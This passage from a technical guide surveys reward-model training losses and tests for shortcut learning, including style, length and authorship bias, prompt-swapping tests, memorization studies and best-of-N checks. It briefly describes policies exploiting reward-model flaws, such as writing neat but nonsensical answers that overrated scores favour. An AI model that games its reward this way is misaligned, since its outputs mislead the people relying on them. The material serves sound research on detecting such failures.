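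| Model and data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | 95.3% → 95.8% | 40.4% → 39.8% | 78.0% → 78.0% | 75.4% → 80.7% |
| Llama, Unified-Feedback | 95.5% → 96.9% | 49.9% → 49.8% | 81.7% → 84.2% | 71.7% → 76.9% |
| Gemma, Skywork | 81.3% → 83.8% | 73.4% → 73.5% | 82.4% → 82.5% | 77.5% → 80.7% |
| Llama, Skywork | 86.0% → 83.8% | 78.3% → 78.7% | 89.9% → 88.8% | 67.1% → 74.6% |

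Reasoning improved by 3 to 8 points in all four settings. The improvement also held across five models trained with each loss on 40,000 pairs, with an average gain of 5.2 points and a reported error of 2.1. On the pairs where the two kinds of model disagreed, NormBT's advantage was largest at small distances, consistent with the theory.

NormBT improved Reasoning but hardly changed Chat Hard, whereas the borrowed answers and ties in *RRM* helped Chat Hard and hurt Reasoning. The two studies used different models and data, but the contrast suggests that they fixed different problems. NormBT strengthens weak training signals already in the data, while *RRM* makes artifacts less useful to the reward model.

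The gains were smaller on some harder benchmarks. For one Gemma model, overall accuracy rose from 57.9% to 59.0% on RM-Bench, which tests right and wrong answers in different styles, and from 30.1% to 34.2% on RewardBench 2. On RM-Bench's hard split, where style favors the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 29.5% to 32.5%. Random guessing would get 50%, so the model still relied heavily on style.

Xie and colleagues also used reward models to pick the best of up to 402 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. A larger reward model gave higher scores to the answers picked with NormBT, but it was also trained on Unified-Feedback, so it may share any shortcuts that the dataset encourages.

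The ablations, all on Gemma and Unified-Feedback, show that the details matter:

| Training method | Reasoning | RewardBench average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary loss | 75.4% | 72.3% |
| NormBT | 80.7% | 73.6% |
| NormBT without the running average | 65.0% | 67.8% |
| NormBT with representations averaged over the whole answer | 71.0% | 69.7% |
| NormBT with cosine similarity instead of distance | 75.4% | 71.9% |
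| Ordinary loss with layer normalization before the score | 73.2% | 72.3% |
| Ordinary loss with gradient clipping | 78.0% | 72.7% |

Distances drift during training, so without the running average the typical weight drifts too, which changes the overall size of the updates. Averaging over the whole answer works badly because the last layer uses only the final token's representation, and the gradient depends on that one. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of a batch's combined update, achieved about half of NormBT's gain on Reasoning, so some of the benefit may come from limiting very large updates.

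NormBT's gain may also depend on the optimizer. Xie and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, in which larger gradients produce larger steps. Adam, which is more common for language models, rescales the combined gradient of the batch, so it would not remove the imbalance between pairs within it.

NormBT can also give too much weight to arbitrary labels, because two answers can be close when they are equally good as well as when one contains a subtle error. If the rejected answer to the coat question is the 72 solution with one word changed, the label is meaningless, but NormBT greatly increases its weight. Xie and colleagues' datasets contained few such pairs, because people had labelled or curated most of the data and pairs with identical ratings had already been filtered out. They warn that noisier data would need more care.

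### Margin terms and label smoothing

Older methods change the prediction error and leave the distance alone. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language models of that name, subtracts a number m from the margin inside the loss:

loss = −log σ(r_c − r_r − m)

A larger m means that labellers saw a bigger difference between the answers. In an example from Lambert, the two answers are rated 5 and 2, so m is 3. If the cartoonish pair has an m of 3, its prediction error at a margin of 2 rises from 0.12 to 0.73, and its pull rises from 1.19 to 7.3. The term therefore makes training keep adjusting the model on pairs that it already ranks correctly.

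Meta's results fit this account. The margin term improved accuracy on pairs with a clear difference in quality, and a larger margin improved it further but reduced accuracy on similar pairs. The term also pushed scores toward extreme values. Lambert reports that Meta dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains diminished with scale. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) still gives larger margins to stronger preferences, but estimates their strength from judgments of which of two preferences is stronger.

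Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, subtracted the batch's average margin from the margin of each pair that fell below that average. This gives more weight in training to the pairs that the model finds hard. On a test set of helpful and harmless conversations, accuracy rose from 58.9% to 65.2% for a model with 410 million parameters, but only from 71.7% to 72.0% for one with 7 billion. The method can do little to offset the effect of the distance between a pair's two answers, because it can at most double the prediction error of an undecided pair, from 0.5 to 1.

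Label smoothing treats every label as if it had a small chance α of being wrong. The prediction error 1 − σ(d) becomes 1 − α − σ(d). With α = 0.1, the error is 0.40 at a margin of 0 and 0.02 at a margin of 2. Above a margin of 2.2 it is negative, so training on the pair lowers its margin.

*AdaJudge* (2026) uses a focal loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by (1 − σ(d))^γ and so further reduces the influence of well-ranked pairs.

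The table applies these methods to the two example pairs. The cartoonish pair has a margin of 2, a distance of 10 and an assumed gap of 3 points between the labellers' ratings of its two answers. The plausible pair has a margin of 0, a distance of 1 and an assumed rating gap of 1 point.

| Method | Pull of cartoonish pair | Pull of plausible pair | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary loss | 1.19 | 0.50 | 2.4 |
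| Rating margin inside the loss | 7.31 | 0.73 | 10 |
| Loss multiplied by rating margin | 3.58 | 0.50 | 7.2 |
| Average margin of 1, hard pairs only | 1.19 | 0.73 | 1.6 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| NormBT, μ = 5.5 | 0.66 | 2.75 | 0.24 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

A low ratio doesn't guarantee a better reward model. Xie and colleagues tested three of the alternatives on Unified-Feedback. Label smoothing lowered Reasoning accuracy from 75.4% to 72.3% with Gemma, but raised it slightly with Llama, from 71.7% to 72.5%. They attribute the drop to weaker updates on close pairs, but label smoothing weakens updates on well-ranked distant pairs even more, so this explanation seems incomplete.

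Placing the rating margin inside the loss lowered the Reasoning score for both models, but multiplying the loss by the margin raised it to 78.1% for Gemma and 72.8% for Llama. This could be because a large difference in ratings doesn't always mean the two answers are very different. A program with one fatal bug may get a much lower rating than a nearly identical program that works, and giving that pair extra weight would teach the model something about correctness.

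### Down-weighting pairs that depend on style

Distance says nothing about why two answers differ. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, instead reduced the weight of pairs that the model seems to rank by style. They made copies of each chosen answer with surface changes, such as removing headings, cutting repetition or replacing confident phrases with neutral ones. For maths and code, the copies had to keep every number. During training, the current reward model scores these copies, and the pair's weight is

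weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

The sensitivity s is the average change in the margin, plus a penalty for each copy that scores below the rejected answer. For example, if removing a bold heading and "Here is the solution" from the start of a chosen answer lowers its margin from 2.0 to 1.4, then s is 0.6 and the weight is 0.4.

They trained reward models on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, using a public set of human preferences called HelpSteer3. RM-Bench accuracy changed as follows:

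| Model | Maths | Code | Hard split | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.3% → 69.2% | 62.6% → 63.4% | 41.3% → 50.0% | 69.0% → 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.8% → 71.0% | 60.8% → 62.6% | 49.8% → 54.4% | 72.2% → 74.2% |

The method improved results much more on the hard split than in maths and code. This suggests that it mainly reduced reliance on style and did less to improve judgements of correctness.

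The weights need to be recalculated as the model changes. When Liu, Miao and colleagues calculated them only once, before training, overall accuracy on Qwen3-4B fell to 66.4%, below the accuracy with the ordinary loss. Recalculating them throughout training added 12–13% overhead. Using the edited answers as extra training pairs, in addition to weighting, lowered accuracy from 73.1% to between 71.8% and 72.6%.

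DynaCF would probably not reduce the weight of the pair made up of the 72 solution and the rant. The 72 solution has no headings or filler to remove, so DynaCF can't make a usable edited copy, and a pair without one keeps its full weight. The method tests whether the model depends on the chosen answer's decoration, but the problem with this pair is in the rejected answer, which DynaCF never edits.

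### Penalizing known shortcuts

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, by Ye, Zheng and Zhang, describes a method called PRISM, which starts from a list of suspected shortcuts. The program measures length and variety of vocabulary directly, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy. The loss is

loss = −log σ(d − λ₁K) + λ₂R

K measures how similar the two answers are on the listed features. It comes from the theory of group-invariant kernels, which are similarity measures that stay the same under a chosen set of transformations, here changes such as making an answer longer or more flattering. In practice, K is a weighted sum of terms of the form exp(−(difference in feature)² / width²). It is 1 when the answers match on every feature and close to 0 when they differ widely. K acts as a margin that requires a larger reward gap for pairs that the shortcuts can't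 separate. R is the sum of squared correlations between the reward and each feature across a batch, so it penalizes a model whose scores rise or fall with a feature such as length.

Both λ₁ and λ₂ stayed between 0.01 and 0.1. At a margin of zero, the K term can therefore raise the prediction error from 0.500 to at most 0.525, so the correlation penalty probably accounts for more of the effect.

On RewardBench, PRISM scored 93.1% on Reasoning and 68.3% on Chat Hard, compared with 86.4% and 65.1% for an ordinary reward model built on the same language model, Llama-3 8B. On RM-Bench, the scores it gave responses were almost uncorrelated with length, tone or sycophancy.

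Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the method works better when the shortcuts are known in advance. The list of shortcuts also has to exclude qualities that make an answer good. Theirs included GPT-4o's rating of helpfulness, and penalizing the reward's correlation with that rating could discourage the model from rewarding helpful answers.

### What reweighting can't do

A pair's weight changes the size of its update to the model but not the direction. Suppose the representations are fixed and w, the last layer's weights, starts at zero. Each pair then adds a positive multiple of h_c − h_r to w, and reweighting changes only the multiples. If every pair has the same mix of correctness and polish, as the cartoonish pairs in the two-weight example do, w ends up with that mix under any weighting.

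NormBT would do almost nothing on such data, because every distance would be close to the average. PRISM's penalty doesn't reweight pairs, but it would fail too. If the correct answers are always the polished ones, any score that ranks the pairs correctly also correlates with polish.

Reweighting can help when the data contains some pairs with plausible errors but more with obvious ones. If 1% of 80,000 pairs have plausible errors, the model has 800 of them to learn from. Giving those 800 pairs ten times the weight increases their influence on training, but it adds no new kinds of error, and any wrong labels among them also count ten times as much.

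## How to tell whether a reward model has learned a different task

The two-weight reward model ranked every held-out cartoonish pair correctly but still scored the 76 solution above a scrappy right answer. To find out which task a reward model has learned, researchers have to change something that matters to either the real task or a possible fake one, but not both. They have changed the prompt, the style of the wrong answers and the training set, and have also checked the answers a model selects.

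### Hiding or swapping the prompt

One test comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Doing the task properly requires the premise, but the classifier got about 67% right on one large dataset and 53% on another, where guessing would get about a third. Crowd workers had written the hypotheses and left clues in them. For example, contradictions often contained a negation.

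A developer can delete the prompts from the preference data and train a reward model on the answers alone. High accuracy then means that the model doesn't need the prompt to tell the preferred answer from the rejected one.

This isn't always a fault. Someone who knows how percentages work can reject the 76 solution without seeing the coat question, because a discount followed by a tax doesn't add up to a "net change of −5%". Of the four wrong answers, only the train answer can't be rejected without its question, because its arithmetic is right. The test therefore measures relevance better than correctness.

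It also measures what the data allows a model to do without the prompt, which may differ from what a model does when it has the prompt. Srikanth and Rudinger made this point about natural language inference in the title of a 2022 paper, *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*.

Researchers can test a trained reward model by keeping the answers and swapping the prompts. Shen and colleagues did this with Contrast Instructions (2024), a set of similar instructions that need different answers. A good reward model should score each answer highest under its own instruction, but the reward models of the time did far worse at this than people. For the coat question, a contrasting prompt could have the shop take 20% off and then add 25% tax. The final price would then be 80, so the 72 solution should score lower than it did under the original question.

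Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, on answer pairs from two of its training datasets. They replaced each prompt with random prompts from the same dataset and measured the reward margin, which is the difference in reward between the two answers. The margins stayed close to their original values, so the model seemed to prefer one answer over the other almost regardless of the question.

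They then split the reward into two parts:

r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y)

The prompt-free reward r₂ depends only on the answer, and the prompt-related reward r₁ is the rest. The margin splits the same way, into Δr₁ and Δr₂. To find Δr₂ for a pair of answers, they look for the number that satisfies

average over prompts x of σ(Δr(x) − Δr₂) = 1/2

Once Δr₂ is subtracted, the model should favor neither answer on average. The left side of the equation falls steadily as Δr₂ rises, so a binary search can find the value without an extra model. Suppose a pair has a margin of 3 under its own prompt and margins of 2 and 1 under two others, and all three prompts count equally. Then Δr₂ is 2, and 1 point of the original margin depends on the prompt.

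Mao and colleagues derived the condition from information theory. They required that the preference given by r₁ carry no information about the preference that remains when the prompt is averaged out, and that the preference given by r₂ carry no information beyond that remaining preference. A useless split, with one part infinitely large and the other infinitely negative, also meets these requirements, because both preferences become constants and carry no information. To rule this out, they also required the r₁ preference to be as uncertain as possible across the dataset, and proved that the equation above gives the best solution.

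However, a margin can be prompt-free even when the reward model hasn't learned a shortcut. The average weights each prompt by how likely it is to produce those two answers. Hardly any prompt except the coat question would produce the 72 and 76 solutions, so with exact weights, nearly the whole margin would count as prompt-free, even in a reward model that had calculated the percentages.

Mao and colleagues used the split to choose training data. At each step they updated the model on the pairs with small prompt-free margins and returned the others to the pool. They report that this improved both the reward model and the policies trained with it.

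Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, found that reward models' scores do depend on the prompt. They scored each response in a set of human-rated conversations under its own prompt and under four random ones. Across seven reward models, the response scored highest under its own prompt 88% to 99% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The researchers also replaced the responses with a stock reply, "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help." The original prompt then gave the highest score only 19% to 21% of the time, so the result doesn't come from some prompts getting higher scores regardless of the response.

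The two findings are compatible. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

| Answer | Under the coat question | Under a question about a train |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 72 solution | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 76 solution | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Reward margin | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both answers score 3 points higher under the right prompt than under the wrong one, so this model passes the matching test. But the margin between them doesn't change, so the model would appear to ignore the prompt in Mao and colleagues' test. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that tests based on margins cancel any shift that both answers share, so a developer should look at the separate scores as well as the margin.

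Even a good result on both is weak evidence that a model rewards correct answers. A model that only checks whether the answer shares some words with the question would match most answers to their prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski made the task harder by having a language model write three related prompts that asked for something else. For most of the models, the drop in score was clearly smaller than with random prompts. For ArmoRM, the drop shrank from 3.7 to 1.9 standard deviations.

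Formatting can also distort the result. Leaving out the marker that ends the text shrank the drop under random prompts by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations for four of the five models that use such a marker. A developer who makes this mistake could wrongly conclude that a reward model's scores don't depend on the prompt.

### Predicting the label from surface features

A developer can look for shortcuts in the pairs before training. The simplest check is to count how often the chosen answer is longer. But checks like this only find shortcuts that someone has thought of.

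In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated the search for surface patterns. They showed GPT-4o batches of examples without their labels and asked it to propose patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. A second language model checked the code. They then ran every pattern on the whole dataset, kept those associated with a label after correcting for the number of patterns tried, and confirmed each one on examples they had set aside.

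They developed the method for text classifiers and also applied it to RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models. The table lists some of the patterns they found. An odds ratio of 1 means the pattern is not associated with the label.

| Part of RewardBench 2 | Pattern | More common in | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | A refusal phrase, when the prompt involves personal information | Chosen | 161 |
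| Safety | "Sorry" or another apology | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Maths | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Maths | "Step by step" | Chosen | 3.75 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 |
| Factuality | Markdown headings | Chosen | 2.83 |

In the maths part, half of the answers containing "step by step" were chosen, compared with about 21% of the other answers (implied by an odds ratio of 3.75). The phrase doesn't indicate whether the maths is right, so a reward model that favored it would score somewhat better without learning to judge correctness.

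Some of the other patterns are closer to the real task. A reward model should usually prefer a refusal when someone asks for a stranger's home address. In the Ties part, which has questions with several right answers, the names of the Harry Potter houses had an odds ratio of 3.6 in favor of the chosen answers. Ravuru and Srivastava call this annotation noise. It seems more likely that one question asked for a Hogwarts house, in which case the names were right answers. A person has to read the list and decide which patterns are shortcuts.

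The search also can't find shortcuts that can't be written as a line of code, such as a confident tone or a preference for certain topics. In the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived. This could mean that the answers have no surface differences, or that they have differences the method can't express.

RewardBench 2 is test data, and Ravuru and Srivastava didn't check whether any reward model used these patterns, so their results are a warning about the benchmark more than about the models. Developers would get the most use from running the same search on their training pairs, because a reward model can learn a strong pattern in them.

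### Comparing pairs seen and unseen in training

A reward model that ranks a pair correctly only after training on it has memorized something about that pair. If it ranks the pair correctly even without training on it, it has learned a rule from other pairs, which could be the intended rule or a shortcut.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured memorization by training the same reward model on 25 random subsets of a dataset. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. A pair's memorization score is the average probability that models trained on it gave to the correct ranking, minus the average for the other models. For example, averages of 0.95 and 0.60 would give a score of 0.35. Each subset included either all of a person's pairs or none of them, because otherwise a model could learn that person's taste from some pairs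 and apply it to the missing ones.

They used two datasets of conversations rated by the people who took part in them. PRISM has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 people, with answers from 21 language models. The other, which they call Community, has 137,000 pairs from about 770 people, and each set of four answers comes from a single language model. They built the reward models on Llama-3.2-1B. A smaller set of runs with a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions.

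They then described every answer with 84 features, such as length, emotion, politeness, flattery and whether it did what the user asked. They trained a small neural network to use the differences between the two answers in a pair to predict how well the reward models would do on that pair. Finally, they calculated Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features that contributed to it.

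The reward models did best on easy training pairs, those whose two answers had very different user ratings. On unseen pairs, a larger difference hardly helped, except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because a good model would get easy pairs right without having seen them and use its capacity to memorise hard ones.

The PRISM result may partly reflect the training method, which included the rating difference in the loss. As Meta's margin term showed, this keeps training the model on pairs it already ranks correctly. But the same pattern appeared in Community, where the reward model had no direct access to the rating differences. Pairs with large rating differences also don't necessarily include an obviously bad answer, because people can rate two well-written answers very differently.

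In PRISM, the strongest influence was which language model had written each answer. The reward models scored answers from some language models higher than others, and these were largely the ones people preferred too. When a person had preferred an answer from a less popular language model, the reward models did moderately worse on pairs they had trained on and much worse on pairs they hadn't. They seem to have learned a rule that answers from the popular language models win, and memorized the exceptions.

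If the chosen answers all come from a strong model and the rejected ones from a weak model, a reward model can learn to recognize which model wrote an answer instead of judging which answer is better. This shortcut is dangerous because it fits every training pair, leaving no exceptions to memorize. It is also useless once the reward model has to compare several answers by the same policy. On PRISM, the reward models did worse when both answers in a pair came from the same model, particularly on pairs they had trained on.

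A related risk is that a reward model will favor text like that of the language model it was built on. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models acting as judges recognize and favor their own answers. The PRISM experiment can't show whether reward models inherit this preference, because all of its reward models came from one family.

In Community, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these people's English or the topics they discussed. But almost all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment, so the reward models may have learned patterns that came from how the data was collected.

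By contrast, the reward models relied on length and on whether an answer complied with the request even more for new pairs than for familiar ones. Preferring the longer answer, or the one that did what the user asked, is an easy rule to apply when a model has no other way to tell the two answers apart.

The evidence is indirect, and all of these results are correlations. The features explained about half of the variation in the reward models' performance on unseen PRISM pairs and 38% in Community. A preference for certain language models' answers may partly reflect quality, since better models write better answers. Because the labels are personal preferences, neither dataset can be used to test whether a reward model recognises a wrong answer.

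### Changing the suspected feature

To show that a model uses a shortcut, researchers have to change the shortcut and leave everything else alone.

Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, tried this on GooseReason-0.7M, a set of 700,000 multiple-choice questions. Its makers took real documents, removed an important passage from each, and had a language model write wrong replacements. The right answer is therefore always original text and the wrong ones are always synthetic. A model trained on these questions could learn to recognise synthetic text without reasoning.

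Xin first tested whether a classifier could tell real options from synthetic ones using five statistics, including the share of rare words and how much sentence length varied. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random real option above a random synthetic one, was 0.562 over 315,499 options, compared with 0.5 for chance.

| Subject | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Maths | 0.584 |
| Other science and engineering | 0.583 |
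| Code | 0.416 |

After seeing the code result, Xin read ten of the questions. In all ten, the wrong option was the real code with one small change, such as "<" turned into ">". Xin attributes the low value to this. But nearly identical options should give a value close to 0.5, and 0.416 is too far below that to be chance with more than 100,000 options. If the classifier trained on all three subjects together, it may have learned a rule from maths and science that works in reverse on code. A simpler classifier got 0.503 on code, so the reversal may depend on the type of classifier.

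Xin then removed the difference by having a language model paraphrase every option, right or wrong, so that all of them were synthetic. For code, the model only renamed variables and changed the formatting, because a full paraphrase might have repaired the deliberate bugs. Xin trained one policy on the original questions and another on the paraphrased ones, and tested both on three versions of 900 new questions.

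| Policy trained on | Original options | All options paraphrased | Paraphrased, with one original wrong option put back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original questions | 28.3% | 21.2% | 19.1% |
| Paraphrased questions | 29.9% | 23.3% | 20.7% |

Xin expected the restored option to mislead the first policy more than the second policy if training on the original questions had taught the first to rely on the artifact. The first policy lost 2.1 points and the second lost 2.7, so there was no sign that the first had learned to rely on it.

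This is weak evidence, because neither policy had learned much. With four options, random guessing would score 25%, and both policies scored below that on the two altered versions. Each policy was trained only once, for 60 steps, and chance could easily produce the difference between 2.1 and 2.7 points on 900 questions.

Another problem with the design is that the restored option is a wrong one and so was written by a language model. A policy that had learned to prefer human text would have no reason to choose it. A stronger test would put human text in a wrong option, or paraphrase only the right one. The study also trained policies with an automatic check of the chosen letter as the reward, so its results don't apply directly to reward models.

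Xin's distinction between a detectable artifact and a learned shortcut is still right, and Ravuru and Srivastava have better evidence for it. They asked GPT-4o to remove a surface pattern from language-inference examples without changing the correct label, then measured how much a classifier's prediction changed. Removing one kind of word overlap between the two sentences lowered the classifier's probability for "follows" by 15 percentage points. A person checked 100 of the edits, drawn from two tasks, and found that 94 preserved the label.

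They tested ten patterns on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that researchers still use as classifiers. BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on only six, although both had trained on the same data. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, had no clear effect on either model. The test had only 27 edited examples for that pattern, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

In film reviews, words such as "superb" had odds ratios of around 5, but removing them had almost no effect on BERT. The rest of a review usually conveys the same opinion, so BERT didn't depend on any particular word. A high odds ratio is a reason to run an intervention, such as removing the word, but it doesn't show on its own that the model depends on that word.

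A developer can test whether a phrase affects a reward model's scores by adding it to an answer and scoring the answer again. Suppose the model gives 1.2 to the correct solution, which answers 72, and 0.5 to the wrong one, which answers 76. If adding "Let me help you solve this step by step" to the start of the wrong solution raises its score to 1.6, the phrase alone has moved it above the correct one. One such case could be a fluke, so the developer would repeat the test on a few hundred answers and measure the average change in score and how many rankings flip.

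An edit can change more than its target. For example, removing the headings from a long answer also makes it harder to follow, which is a good reason for a lower score. Ravuru and Srivastava also removed several patterns at once when they occurred together, so their figures are upper limits on each pattern's effect.

### Using wrong answers that look good

All of these methods require the developer to suspect a particular shortcut, or at least to have a list of candidate features. A developer who doesn't know what the shortcut is can instead use test pairs in which most shortcuts would lead the model to prefer the wrong answer.

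*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng et al., 2024) introduced LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. The wrong answer may be more polished or have a more engaging tone. Much of the Chat Hard category in RewardBench comes from LLMBar. The ordinary reward model in the *RRM* experiments was nearly perfect on Chat but close to chance on Chat Hard, so its score on ordinary conversations was very weak evidence that it could tell whether an answer did what the user asked.

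RM-Bench separates style from correctness more carefully. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, both written in three styles: short, long, and long with Markdown. The wrong answer has the more elaborate style on the hard split, and the right answer has it on the easy split.

A reward model that judged only by style and preferred elaborate answers would get 100% on the easy split and 0% on the hard one. A model that ignored style and couldn't judge correctness would get about 50% on both. The gap in accuracy between the splits therefore measures how much a model relies on style, and its accuracy on pairs of answers in the same style measures how well it recognises errors.

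When RM-Bench came out in 2024, leading reward models averaged 46.6% on the hard comparisons. In the 2026 experiments with NormBT and DynaCF, the repaired reward models scored between 32.5% and 54.4%, though these were small models and don't represent the best available. A model that scores near 50% may be guessing, or it may recognise the error in many comparisons and prefer the wrong answer for its style in just as many. Its results on the other splits would help show which.

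For most prompts, RewardBench 2 sets one right answer against three wrong ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time, rather than the 50% expected with only one wrong answer. The 34.2% that Xie and colleagues reached with NormBT is therefore not far above chance.

Good results can still be misleading, because Ravuru and Srivastava's patterns would help a reward model on parts of this benchmark. A model that gave long answers low scores would do well on Focus, where long answers are usually wrong. That rule would help less on other parts, so a developer should check the results for each part as well as the average.

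A benchmark also contains only the errors that its makers thought of or collected. A reward model that recognises a wrong percentage may miss an invented citation. Developers who need a reward model for a particular kind of prompt will probably have to build some of their own test pairs. A few hundred would be enough to detect a serious fault.

### Selecting by score and checking the result

The most direct test is to let the reward model pick answers or train a policy, then judge the results without using its scores.

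To test a reward model for best-of-N sampling, a developer has it choose from 1, 4, 16, 64 and more answers to each prompt, then checks the chosen answers independently. In maths, a program can compare the final number with the known one. If the reward model's average score for the chosen answers keeps rising while their accuracy levels off or falls, it is choosing wrong answers that it overrates, as Cobbe and colleagues' verifier did.

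The check has to be independent of the reward model being tested. A second reward model trained on the same preferences, like the one Xie and colleagues used as a judge, may share the first one's mistakes and so fail to detect them.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested a different kind of selection, in which a reward model picks the best answers from a pool that covers many prompts. Developers often filter training data this way. The researchers' pool had 1,512 answers to 378 prompts, and each answer had a human helpfulness rating from 0 to 4. They kept the 30% of answers with the highest reward model scores and averaged their human ratings.

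Random selection would have given an average of 2.83, and selection by the human ratings would have given 3.73. Six public reward models achieved between 3.20 and 3.33, so their scores were clearly useful but fell well short of the human ratings. Most of the shortfall came from keeping too many answers to some prompts and too few to others, and only about a tenth came from misranking answers to the same prompt.

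The ordinary training loss doesn't change when a constant is added to all the scores for one prompt, so training could add 10 to every score for the coat question without penalty. That would push all the coat answers, including the 76 solution, into the selected set.

To test whether training could fix this, they trained reward models on human ratings with three versions of the loss. One version also taught the model the average rating of the answers to each prompt. Another used averages that belonged to other prompts, and the last left the averages out. The results for the 1.7-billion-parameter models, on 1,123 new prompts, were:

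| Training target | Pairs ranked correctly | Average rating of selected answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct averages | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| Averages from other prompts | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| No averages | 76.1% | 3.226 |

The model that was best at ranking pairs selected the worst set of answers. The differences are small, but the model with correct averages selected better answers than the other two in all five repetitions. So a reward model can pass every test based on pairs and still filter answers poorly, even if it hasn't learned a shortcut.

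The other tests also predicted this outcome poorly. Of the nine scorers compared, the one with the highest RewardBench accuracy and the one that penalized wrong prompts most heavily both selected less helpful answers than the best scorer, by between 0.04 and 0.09 points.

A further test is to train a policy, but the result can be hard to interpret. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered a pool of preference data with two versions of the scores and trained a policy on each selection. Although the two selections were very different, both policies won only 50% to 51% of comparisons against the model they started from. The language models that judged the comparisons often changed their verdict when the order of the two answers changed. A result like this could mean that the filtering didn't help or that the judges couldn't detect the improvement.

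Developers also can't tell from a bad outcome alone which shortcut caused it. A good outcome may not last. For example, a reward model that relies on neatness will do no harm if every candidate answer is neat, but the fault will appear once a policy starts to write neat answers that make no sense. Developers therefore need to repeat the check as the policy changes.

### An order for running the tests

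The cheapest tests look at the training data and come first, because a fault found there saves a training run.

1. **Read some pairs.** Xin found out how the code options were made by reading ten questions. Fifty pairs, with the labels covered, are enough to notice whether the wrong answer is usually obvious at a glance.
2. **Look for surface patterns in the training pairs.** Compare length, formatting and authorship between chosen and rejected answers, then search for phrases. A small model trained without the prompts will show how far the answers alone give the label away. If a single feature predicts most of the labels, fix the data before going on.
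3. **Train the reward model and test it on wrong answers that look good.** Include pairs in which both answers have the same style and pairs in which style favors the wrong one. If accuracy is near 50% on the first kind, the model can't recognise the errors. If it is high on the first kind and low on the second, the model can recognise them but lets style decide.
4. **Swap the prompts.** Use random prompts to check that the model notices irrelevant answers, then prompts with one important detail changed. Record the score of each answer as well as the margin.
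5. **Edit the features that looked suspicious.** Add each one to wrong answers, remove it from right ones, and count how many rankings change. Features that have no effect on the scores can stay in the data for now.
6. **Select answers and check them independently.** Use candidates from the policy that the reward model will train, and increase their number until accuracy stops rising.

Training 25 reward models on different subsets, as Verhoeven and colleagues did, costs too much for a routine check. It makes more sense when many developers will use the dataset, or when a reward model keeps failing and nobody can find the reason.

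If the final check fails after the others have passed, the wrong answers with the highest scores are the most useful thing to examine. They often share a feature that nobody thought to test, and a developer can write new test pairs for that feature and run the edits again.

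## Wrong answers sampled from models

A developer can check a reward model's top-rated answers for mistakes and add those mistakes to the next round of training. The simplest way to collect rejected answers is to check sampled answers across a whole dataset. A language model writes several answers to each prompt, a program or a judge checks them, and the ones that fail become the rejected responses. This is a form of rejection sampling. The term usually describes keeping the answers that pass and training the policy on them, but training a reward model requires the failures as well.

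For the coat question, a program can compare each final number with 72. Sixteen answers from a small language model might turn out like this:

| What the answer does | Final price | Number of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Works out both percentages | 72 | 10 |
| Subtracts 20% from 25% | 76 | 2 |
| Forgets the tax | 60 | 1 |
| Adds 20 instead of 20% | 80 | 1 |
| Repeats one sentence until it hits the length limit | None | 1 |
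| Stops halfway through the first line | None | 1 |

The ten right answers and six wrong ones give 60 possible pairs.

If the wrong answers come from the same policy that the reward model will later score, the errors in training match the errors in the answers it will score. When that policy writes both the chosen and the rejected answers, a habit such as opening with a greeting is about equally common in each, so the reward model learns to give it almost no weight. The reward model gives large weights to features that separate the policy's right answers from its wrong ones, which are the features best-of-N sampling needs.

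However, the program checks only the final number, so it treats the endless repetition and the solution that gives 76 as equally wrong. Two of the six failures in the table are obviously broken, and a reward model can reject both by checking whether the answer ends properly. A developer can remove them by discarding answers that state no price.

Some prompts produce no usable pair. If the policy answers correctly with probability p, the chance that 16 answers include at least one right and one wrong is 1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶. This is 81% when p is 0.9 but 15% when p is 0.99. Sampling 64 answers when p is 0.99 raises the chance to 47%.

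### Choosing errors that fool the current model

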